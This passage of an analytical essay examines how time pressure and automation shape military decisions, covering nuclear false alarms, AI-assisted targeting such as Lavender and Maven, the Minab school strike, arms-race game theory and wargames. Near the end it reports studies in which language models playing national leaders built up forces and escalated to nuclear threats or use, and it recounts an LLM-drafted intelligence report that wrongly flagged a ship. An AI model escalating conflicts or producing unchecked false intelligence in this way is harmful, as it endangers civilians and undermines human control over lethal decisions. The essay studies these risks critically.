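Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig accepts Petrov's description of events but disputes this conclusion in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022). The computer sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three levels of command above Petrov would have assessed it. Podvig also argues that Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their territory before firing. After a warning, they would at most have issued a preliminary command that prepared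 the forces to retaliate.

If Podvig is right, Soviet policy gave leaders more time than American policy did, and Petrov was one of several safeguards. But Petrov did not know what his superiors would do if he confirmed the attack, and nobody knows now what they would have done.

### The Norwegian rocket

The fourth alarm involved a real rocket, which Norwegian and American scientists launched from the Norwegian coast on 25 January 1995 to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the message did not reach the radar crews. To them, the rocket's path resembled that of an American Trident missile. A submarine might fire such a missile to blind Russian radars with a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere before a larger attack.

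Tracking the rocket for longer resolved the doubt. Officers at the warning station saw that it was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island, and posed no threat to Russia. Most of the accounts collected in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) say this happened within minutes, though one describes a crisis of about half an hour.

Those accounts disagree about whether the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin in time for a decision. Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and followed the rocket's path with his generals. The former CIA official Peter Pry called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin in time and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at three out of ten. A Russian newspaper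 suggested at the time that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of Russia's power while its army was struggling in Chechnya.

### How waiting improved accuracy

In both American cases, a second kind of sensor exposed the mistake. Satellites detect a missile's heat and radars detect the missile itself, so a single fault is unlikely to mislead both. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a warning is real, and a second sensor would detect a real attack 95 per cent of the time and show nothing during this kind of false alarm. If the second sensor shows nothing, the chance of an attack falls to about 0.6 per cent. In a crisis, the officer might start at 50 per cent, and the same result would lower the chance only to about 5 per cent.

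The second sensor has to be independent of the first. In 1979 several command centres received the same false warning from NORAD, but that did not confirm it. The direct lines from the sensors helped because they gave the centres an independent check. The matching reports of the Patriot batteries that shot down the F-18 were not confirmation either.

Petrov used a plausibility check, which is quicker because it needs no new data but is also easier to fool. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* describes the simulated data of 1979 as imitating a large Soviet attack, and an attack of that size was believable. In 1995 the Russians feared an attack that would begin with a single missile, and Petrov's reasoning would have dismissed such an attack.

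Both checks work only if people are allowed to wait for them. On 3 October 1979 a radar on the American west coast reported "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), a memo written that day, Odom recalls wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing Brzezinski and Brown into the call but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of an old rocket falling out of orbit.

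Starting the bombers' engines also made waiting easier, because the crews could escape an attack without committing anyone to launch a weapon. But an enemy may see these precautions and mistake them for preparations to attack. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the 1979 alarm, and an American official could not assure reporters that a future false alarm would never set off a chain reaction.

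### Only the alarms that ended well

Chambers and colleagues state that officials correctly identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision. This is encouraging, but we would see the same record even if the risk had been high, because a nuclear war started by a false alarm might have left nobody to study it.

The sample of serious alarms is also small. Hart and Goldwater count 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980. Only four alarms led to the more senior threat assessment conference, and one of those concerned real Soviet missiles fired in training. If each of the four had carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, all four would still have ended safely about two-thirds of the time.

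How far each alarm got is better evidence. None of the American alarms led to the highest-level conference, which brings in the president. If officers had often been close to a mistaken launch, more alarms would probably have reached that level. Yeltsin's briefcase may be an exception, depending on whose account is right.

This evidence comes mostly from one country and from peacetime. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the American alarms, argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. The records also can't show how often doubt would delay the response to a real attack, because none has occurred. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers of 1980 could have handled a real attack that followed a stream of false data.

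### Where extra minutes would go

The current argument about AI in nuclear warning is partly about whether leaders would get the time it saves. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software could help by combining satellite and radar data, comparing a launch's heat with that of known missiles and detecting faulty sensors. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. Checks like these might have exposed the 1980 fault in seconds, although NORAD's own remedy was much simpler, changing the test message and giving staff a display of what they were sending.

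Agahi also warns that software may detect a launch accurately without understanding the political situation, and that officials may rely on it too much. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that AI will speed up escalation and flood leaders with information. Podvig sees the old alarms as a warning about keeping a human in the loop. Officers in 1980 gave great weight to a screen of random numbers even though they had direct sensor data. He thinks a polished assessment from an AI system could be harder to reject, especially if the people officers call for help don't know how the system produced it.

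A recent case shows that quick analysis can prompt a quick response even when no missile is on its way. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A ship moves slowly enough to allow time for checking, so the case illustrates trust in the report more than a shortage of time.

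Some states may also want to give up time to decide. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may take a threat more seriously if nobody can call it off, but then nobody can correct a false alarm. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system was a partial precedent. If nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could order a retaliatory launch. Because such a system is designed to retaliate after an attack, it could also reduce the pressure on leaders to fire on a warning.

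If AI let the president's briefing in Blair's timeline end at minute 7 instead of minute 10, and the deadline stayed at minute 17, the president would have ten minutes to decide instead of seven. But military planners could keep the decision time at seven minutes and move the launch three minutes earlier, to give more missiles time to escape.

American planners have faced a similar choice before. In the early 1960s radars gave about 15 minutes of warning, and satellites later raised this to 25–30 minutes. By the late 1970s American war plans included launch under attack, which used much of the added time to get missiles out of their silos. Blair thought this weakened earlier safeguards, such as waiting for confirmation that an attack was in progress. The threat from Soviet submarines also contributed to the change. National Security Archive (2019) cites a 1968 Strategic Air Command history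 that already favoured firing on warning because the submarines might destroy the missiles in their silos.

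## Target lists that outrun their reviewers

Commanders planning air strikes can also use the time that software saves to check more or to act sooner. They usually have more freedom than a president facing a missile warning, because a barracks or a bridge will probably still be there tomorrow. The attacking side therefore largely decides how long its staff may spend reviewing a planned strike.

Military planners call a place that staff can select and study in advance a deliberate target. A lorry being loaded with rockets is a dynamic target, because it appears during the fighting. It may soon leave, which sets a soft deadline for deciding whether to strike it.

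### From sensor data to a strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* is a fictional interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. It follows one dynamic target through the targeting process. Airwars says advanced militaries already use the kinds of software the story describes.

Software that scans satellite images flags unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area, and a machine translation of a text sent from it contains the words "launching soon". The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is unavailable. Phone records match the number to a 30-year-old man called Christo. Another program rates his likelihood of belonging to the enemy force at seven out of ten, just high enough to classify him as a member.

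The words "launching soon" also trigger an emergency procedure that gives the analyst three minutes to review four social media posts, six phone calls and three trips near an enemy base, or about 14 seconds for each. The analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. Commanders quickly send a drone, its software identifies crates and men of military age, and the analyst recommends a strike before the trucks leave.

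The trucks created a deadline, but the three-minute limit came from the army's own procedure and an unchecked translation. If the translation was wrong, the error also left too little time to discover it, much as the Patriot software's false label did for the crew that shot down the Tornado. A second translator on duty might have prevented this.

Real procedures vary between countries, but most include the steps in the table.

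| Step | Work that software can shorten | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Scanning images, messages and phone records for changes | Decide where to look and keep old records up to date |
| Nominating a target | Suggesting and ranking places or people | Decide which suggestions to pursue |
| Identifying it | Translating, matching names and vehicles, summarising documents | Check that the evidence is correct and recent |
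| Legal and collateral review | Estimating blast damage and listing nearby buildings | Judge whether the strike is lawful and worth the harm |
| Approval | Putting the evidence on one screen | Accept, reject or ask for more |
| Strike | Matching weapons and aircraft to targets | Prepare weapons, fly aircraft and sometimes take a last look |
| Assessment | Comparing images from before and after | Decide whether the target was right and correct the list |

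Some judgements are harder to speed up than others. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that a legal adviser in British targeting asks whether a strike would comply with international law, while a policy adviser asks whether it should go ahead. No fixed rule answers the policy adviser's question. For example, a lawful strike may anger a country whose support a peace settlement will need.

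When software speeds up only the steps before review, the review becomes the bottleneck. Suppose finding and identifying a target takes ten hours and the legal and policy review takes 30 minutes. The review is then about 5 per cent of the total. If software cuts the earlier work to ten minutes, the same review makes up 75 per cent of the total, and a commander who wants to go even faster has little else to cut.

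### How much time the software saves

Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command by 2026, said that AI had helped cut processes in the war against Iran from hours or days to seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, describe a similar change but say the work now takes minutes. Neither account gives times for each step. A search for documents about a building could easily be cut to seconds, but legal review could only become that fast if the lawyer no longer exercised judgement.

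Faster software can also give people more time. The Washington Institute reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, said threat intelligence now reaches cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. An aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers about 330 km in 25 minutes, so an earlier warning could let its crew turn away before coming within range of a missile battery.

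These are commanders' claims about their own operations. The US Air Force has made more careful comparisons in a series of experiments called DASH, in which military staff and software solve the same simulated problems. In the second experiment, in 2025, the software produced plans in about ten seconds, while people took about 16 minutes. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said that not all of the software's plans would have worked. The Air Force reported that in the third experiment, 97 per cent of the best software's options were viable, compared with 48 per cent of the options people produced in about 19 minutes. That comparison probably overstates the software's advantage, because it uses the best of several products.

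The time such software saves depends on how much checking its plans need. If an officer takes five minutes to check a plan that the software made in ten seconds, the job takes about a third of the 16 minutes that people needed. But if the software offers ten plans and the officer checks them all, the job takes 50 minutes. The experiments tested how well people and software respond to a given problem, not whether a building on a target list still matches its description.

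### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known claim about hurried review comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published interviews with intelligence officers who had used Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer reported spending 20 seconds on each target. Hill and Gerras also quote a second officer, who said, "You have another 36,000 waiting."

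One officer spending 20 seconds on each target could review 36,000 targets in 200 hours, or 25 eight-hour days. At half an hour per target, the review would take 18,000 hours, which 75 officers could complete in 30 eight-hour days. Suitable analysts may have been scarce, but a large army could probably have found or trained 75 if its commanders had thought the check important enough.

The officers told Abraham that they used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that a check of a sample had found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 36,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,600 were marked wrongly, and confirming that they were men would have caught few of the mistakes.

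The Israeli military, however, told The Guardian that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the legal definition and the military's own rules.

Later reporting also disputes the claim that officers had only seconds to decide. Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the claim was probably wrong. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before a strike.

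These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The officer spoke of 20 seconds "at this stage", so colleagues could have spent longer on the same target before or after him. An army can also require a full examination that some of its officers skip. Records of when officers opened and approved each file would help settle the matter, but Israel has not published any.

If Dwoskin's account is right, more time would not have helped much by itself. Suppose a commander accepts targets that are 80 per cent likely to be militants. An analyst who studies a file for an hour and puts the chance at 85 per cent will approve the target. To prevent more mistaken strikes, the commander would also have to raise the threshold.

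### A thousand targets in a day

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. The software company Palantir built it to combine satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. It can suggest targets, rank them and help staff choose weapons, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

Before 2026, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to perform about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues describe this as cutting the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The staff shrank by about the same factor, so the saving may have been more in labour than in elapsed time. The smaller staff also leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake.

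Emelia Probasco, whose 2024 study is the source of the comparison, also reported that the corps hoped to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If twenty people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

In the war against Iran, American forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, though the targets did not have to be reviewed one at a time. The table shows how much review time different arrangements would allow for 1,000 targets. The United States has not published how many people reviewed the targets, so the table's figure of 20 reviewers comes from the Army exercise.

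| Arrangement | Time for each target |
|---|---|
| One lawyer must clear every target within 24 hours | 86 seconds |
| 20 reviewers share the targets and all work for 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| 20 reviewers share the targets in two 12-hour shifts | 14 minutes |
| Four groups of five each check every target, all working for 24 hours | 7 minutes in each group |
| 20 reviewers share the targets over 30 eight-hour days before the war | 4 hours 48 minutes |

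The average for 20 reviewers is therefore of little use if all their work has to go through one lawyer. Even if every step has enough people, targets that arrive in bursts will have to wait, as in the queueing examples.

Preparation makes the biggest difference. Albergotti, drawing on interviews with former military officials, writes that Central Command maintains a target list compiled over decades and examined by military lawyers. Reviewers look at targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A target struck on the first day could therefore have been studied for many hours over several years. But an old review is only useful if somebody notices what has changed since.

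The pace slowed after the first day. The Washington Institute counts more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or one about every four minutes. Ten reviewers on duty around the clock would have had about 42 minutes for each. But the later targets may have had less preparation, because planners had probably chosen many of the best-studied ones first. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House by July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted.

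Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had "exceedingly small" windows to review intelligence, but he did not say how long those windows were. The published totals are consistent with either hurried reviews or careful ones by a large staff.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts range from 150 to 175.

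The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media.

Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45 on a Saturday morning, at the start of the Iranian working week. At least six precise strikes hit the naval compound and a seventh appears to have hit the school directly, according to *Old intelligence and AI?*, an account of the attack republished by Newswav. This pattern suggests that the missile that hit the school went where planners had sent it, and that they had chosen the wrong target.

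The same account cites a CNN report that Central Command worked out the coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Department of Defense. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of that department, maintains the database of potential targets.

In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based partly on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) summarises the American reporting. Commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the school. American intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that also identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as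 the two central failures.

CCTV reported that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings on the Iran school strike. An investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Lawmakers demanded the results on 13 July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had been with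 a military command for months while leaders delayed ordering the usual intelligence review.

There is strong evidence of American involvement and an outdated target record, because several news organisations reached the same conclusion and satellite images support it. The evidence that people relied too much on Maven is weaker because it comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that outsiders cannot read.

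### Speed, old data or both

The target record had been wrong for years before anyone had to review it quickly. If analysts noticed the change in 2019, the military had at least six years to correct the entry. Albergotti writes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared old and new images. Another hour with the same file might not have changed their conclusion.

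Old data can also cause such a strike without any targeting software. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had nominated the target well before the attack. They meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply office nearby but had worked out its location wrongly, and the databases they used to check the target still showed the embassy at its former address.

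But extra time would have helped reviewers who used it to check sources outside the file. Reuters found the Minab school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti. If a search like that takes ten minutes, searching for all 1,000 of the first day's targets would take about 167 hours, or just over eight hours for 20 people. The United States chose when to start the war, so its staff could have done this in the preceding weeks without delaying any strikes.

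It is less certain whether enough people were available. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists staffing cuts among the causes Bloomberg reported and says the Pentagon's civilian-protection office had lost much of its capacity. Erfan's newsletter openly campaigns against the Trump administration, but it links its account to Bloomberg's investigation. Like a faster campaign, such cuts would reduce the time available for each target.

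Relying on Maven to flag old data would be automation bias, because the staff would have taken the lack of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. Like the sailors on the USS Gettysburg, they needed to know what their equipment could detect before they could tell what it meant when the equipment showed nothing.

In March, American officials had told The New York Times (2026) that the mistake was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably a common human error. This is compatible with the September reports, because Maven may have had no part in choosing the school and staff may still have trusted it to catch a mistake it was not built to catch. Palantir, which sells the software, and the officials, whose organisation used it, both have an interest in how people divide the blame.

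The number of mistaken strikes also depends on the size of the campaign. If one in every 1,000 entries on a target list is out of date, a force that strikes 13,000 targets without catching any of these errors will hit 13 wrong places. A slower campaign against the same targets would hit just as many unless someone used the extra time to find the errors.

Speed makes it harder to learn from the first mistake. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so if staff had needed five days to trace a bad strike to an old database entry, pilots and missile crews would have struck about 1,700 more targets in the meantime. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often comes from "false assumptions that go unchallenged" and that AI can speed up such errors. He thinks the biggest risk is that no one will check the results afterwards.

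Old data is therefore the better-supported explanation for Minab. Speed may have contributed by discouraging a fresh search, but no public evidence shows how long anyone spent on this target or whether a reviewer asked for more time.

### Whether a person's approval is enough

In July 2026, three US House members from both parties introduced a bill to require human oversight or approval when the US military intentionally uses lethal force with AI-enabled weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source.

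Two months later, on 16 September, witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing, titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The five witnesses included Feldstein and staff of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. None represented the Pentagon, so the hearing is better evidence of the critics' concerns than of how military reviewers work.

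The Minab strike supports the witnesses' point. If the usual procedure applied, lawyers had examined the target list and reviewers had looked at the target again shortly before the attack. People could have stopped the strike at several points, but they may all have relied on the same old record.

The bill's requirement for a separate source would go further than approval alone but might not have covered this case. People had probably listed the compound long before Maven existed, so it may not have counted as an AI-generated target. A commander who checked it against the main intelligence database would have been using a source without AI, but that database contained the same mistake. As with the sensors in the nuclear false alarms, a second source helps only if it is independent of the first, and for a building it must also be recent.

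A small team could do such checks. At the campaign's average of 340 targets a day, seven reviewers working eight-hour shifts could spend about ten minutes on each target, enough to compare a current satellite image with an old one and search for the address online.

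## Whether competition forces the pace of war upward

A commander can safely take ten minutes to check each target if the enemy can do little harm in that time, but could lose ships and soldiers by doing so against an equally armed opponent who has stopped checking. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions were bad but faster. Scharre, who repeated the question to 80,000 Hours, fears an arms race in speed, in which armed forces automate to keep up even if they would rather not.

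### The rivalry argument as a game

Suppose two rivals must each choose whether to keep or drop human approval for attacks. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents a similar choice about autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. In such a game, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

In the table, the faster side gains 3 points and the slower side loses 3. A side that drops human approval also loses 1 point for mistakes, such as shooting down its own aircraft. Each cell lists A's score first.

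| | B keeps human approval | B drops human approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 0, 0 | −3, 2 |
| A drops human approval | 2, −3 | −1, −1 |

If B keeps human approval, A scores 2 by dropping it and 0 by keeping it. If B drops it, A loses 1 point by doing the same and 3 by keeping it. A therefore drops human approval either way, and so does B. Both then accept more mistakes without gaining a speed advantage over the other.

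This result depends on the values chosen, because a side gains by dropping human approval only when the benefit of being faster is greater than the harm from the extra mistakes. If those mistakes lose a side 4 points instead of 1, both sides keep human approval without needing any agreement. The argument therefore depends on the assumptions that seconds decide who wins and that a machine's errors do less harm than a person's delay.

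Both assumptions can hold in a duel. Suppose two tanks sight each other at the same moment, and each shot has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. If one crew's first shot lands before the other crew is ready to fire, the slower crew survives to fire back only 20 per cent of the time. Scharre expects armed forces to automate where a split-second advantage like this greatly improves their chances of survival. But if the target is a bridge, a crew that fires ten seconds sooner gains almost nothing, and a mistake may kill civilians.

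A side may also fear being slower more than it values being faster. Suppose a side gains 1 point for being faster, loses 3 for being slower, and loses 2 through mistakes if it drops human approval. Each side now does best by copying the other. If both keep human approval, they score 0, and if both drop it, they lose 2 points each. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites earlier work that describes the race to build superintelligent AI in the same way.

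In a trust dilemma, each side's choice depends on what it believes about the other, and those beliefs are hard to check with automated weapons. A Patriot battery uses the same radar and missiles in automatic and semi-automatic mode, so an enemy cannot easily tell whether a person approved a shot.

Some states will feel more pressure than others. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, argue that a state is more likely to accept risky automation if it fears that an enemy could destroy its nuclear forces before it can retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* gives two reasons for restraint: armed forces want systems that work, and leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates.

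Scharre told 80,000 Hours that armed forces have not widely used the automatic modes of their air and missile defences in combat. The Patriot crews of 1991 and 2003 were exceptions. This suggests that the pressure to drop human approval is weaker than the game implies, although few of these forces have fought an equal opponent. Scharre also disputes that the United States and China are in an AI arms race, according to a summary by his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. He estimates that AI accounts for roughly 1 per cent of the US defence budget and thinks the two countries are instead competing over who can put the technology to use.

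### When machines react to machines

The payoff table counts each side's mistakes separately, but two automated forces could also make each other's mistakes worse. Suppose each side answers an attack with one that is 20 per cent stronger. After ten responses, the attacks are about six times as strong as the first, and after 20, about 38 times. Those 20 responses take more than three hours if people spend ten minutes on each, but only 20 seconds if machines spend one second on each. The rule each side follows causes the escalation, but the speed determines whether anyone has time to change the rule.

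The best-known example of such a loop is the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The US futures and securities regulators investigated it together and reported their findings in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment manager's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts tied to an index of large American companies. It sold in proportion to the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' high-speed programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised trading volume, so the first program sold faster. The price of the contracts fell by more than 5 per cent between 2:41 and 2:45:27.

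At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise. Elsewhere in the market, some shares continued to trade at absurd prices for several minutes. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), said that its safeguards had worked as designed and that the 75,000 contracts made up less than 9 per cent of trading while the program was selling. CME had an interest in defending its market, but the regulators' advisers also thought the five-second pause had worked well. They warned that it might be too short if major news broke, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

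Scharre and others fear a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate a fight before people can stop it. The main difference from a stock-market flash crash is that an exchange can halt all trading at once, because every order passes through its computers. In war, a government can switch off its own machines, but the enemy's may keep firing. A government that pauses alone risks the −3 in the payoff table. Exchanges can also cancel trades, and a low price attracts buyers who push it back up, but nothing similar can reverse the loss of a ship and its crew.

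The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that a flash war could break out even faster than a flash crash, because markets are tightly regulated while military systems face enemies in unpredictable conditions. This argument leaves out the time weapons take to arrive. A missile flying at 300 m/s needs about five and a half minutes to cover 100 km. If each side waits to be hit before it responds, 20 responses take almost two hours. They take much less if each side responds as soon as it detects a launch, but both may then run out of missiles. According to notes on Scharre's book *Army of None*, fights with physical weapons run closer to human speed than electronic warfare does. Cyberattacks already move at machine speed, so they resemble the flash crash more than a naval battle does.

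The risk of escalation also depends on what the weapons target. Two ships whose guns fire only at incoming missiles can sit side by side without starting a fight. An escalation loop requires systems on both sides that attack something other than incoming weapons, or that mistake an aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did in 2003.

If both sides understand this danger, they may choose differently. Suppose that when both forces are automated, their reactions to each other add 3 points to each side's losses. Each side then loses 4 points if both drop human approval, so a side whose rival has already dropped it does better to keep it and lose 3. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Competition no longer leads both sides to automate, but each has a reason to automate first and make sure the other knows.

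### What wargames have found

RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame about these risks, described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). Players represented China, the United States and American allies in a future East Asian crisis in which both sides had many autonomous systems. They could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and sometimes changed this to show resolve. RAND concluded that the systems' speed had led to unintended escalation.

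The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the moves. China followed its AI system's advice and blockaded one Japanese port with one destroyer, which baffled the American players. After the blockade failed, Chinese submarines sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and Chinese forces shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting the submarines. The United States and Japan then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China launched a large missile attack on their fleets.

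Misunderstanding explains these moves at least as well as speed does. China may have thought that attacking uncrewed vehicles carried little risk because nobody would die. The account's clearest example of machine-speed weapons caused no escalation. The United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy during an exercise, and China only watched.

The game gives some support to the rivalry argument. The United States and Japan left more decisions to people, which made escalation less likely but allowed China to take the initiative. Still, this was one exploratory game, and other players might have behaved differently. To find out how much speed mattered, researchers would need to run the same crisis many times with faster and slower systems.

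In newer experiments, AI models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight imaginary countries. Every model tended to build up its armed forces, though it could have disarmed. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), which summarises the experiment, says that none of the models de-escalated over the 14 simulated days. Rivera and colleagues suspect that the models equated military spending with security. If so, the models may have reproduced the logic of the rivalry game without any time pressure.

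Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, comes closer to testing the effect of time. Three AI models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises, 12 of which had a deadline. Payne scored their actions on a scale where 125 marked the start of nuclear threats, 450 the use of smaller nuclear weapons and 1,000 all-out nuclear war. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a median peak of 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in the games with a deadline. Against the other two models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight games with a deadline. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 peaked at around 850 in both kinds of game, so deadlines did not affect every model in the same way.

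However, these deadlines limited the number of turns, not the time a model had to think. A side losing on the last turn risks little by gambling, because the game ends before it faces the consequences. Real wars rarely end at a time both sides know in advance. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. His results are a reason to keep such models away from decisions about nuclear weapons, but they do not show what happens when two forces react to each other in seconds.

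### What faster decisions cannot speed up

Faster decisions may do little to speed up a campaign. Suppose a brigade needs 72 hours between attacks. For six of those hours, everything else waits while its staff make decisions, and the brigade spends the other 66 bringing up fuel and ammunition, repairing vehicles and moving into position. If software made the decisions instantly, the wait between attacks would shorten by only about 8 per cent.

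Weather can also cause delays. In June 1944 the Allies postponed the Normandy landings by a day because of a storm, and making decisions faster would not have let them land sooner. After an air strike, a commander may have to wait for smoke to clear or a satellite to pass overhead before finding out whether the target is destroyed. Political leaders may need days to persuade an ally to let them use its airfields.

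Weapons also run out. If factories delivered 50 interceptors a month, they would need at least four years to replace the 2,400 or more that the Gulf states used in the first month of the 2026 war. The American bombing campaign in the same war slowed after its first day, although the staff presumably had the same software throughout. The cause must have been something other than the speed of decisions, perhaps a shortage of worthwhile targets, aircraft or bombs.

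The war in Ukraine combines fast engagements with slow campaigns. A drone pilot may have only seconds to hit a moving vehicle, but the battle for Bakhmut lasted about ten months. Drones can even slow a campaign, because soldiers and supplies have to move in small groups to avoid them. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that people still controlled most of the drones remotely, so the fighting had not yet pushed people out of the loop. If that changes, jamming may be as strong a reason as speed, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive a pilot's approval.

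The First World War followed a similar pattern. According to Scharre's figures, soldiers advancing over open ground in Napoleon's time faced an average of two shots each, while by 1916 defenders could fire 200 at each attacker. This hundredfold increase in firepower helped produce a stalemate, and armies took more than three years to adapt their tactics.

Even in a slow campaign, a ship's captain has no more than 15 seconds to respond to a missile, but the slower pace gives the captain's superiors weeks to repair equipment, train crews and set limits on automatic fire.

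### How deception punishes haste

The rivalry game assumes that a faster force hits its intended targets, but the enemy will try to prevent that. According to ScienceBlog, a RAND study predicts that armed forces will use "fog of war machines", AI systems that coordinate swarms of decoys to hide the real force. Suppose an enemy sets out four decoys for each real rocket launcher. If every missile hits, a force that fires at everything it detects uses five missiles for each launcher it destroys, so 100 missiles destroy 20 launchers.

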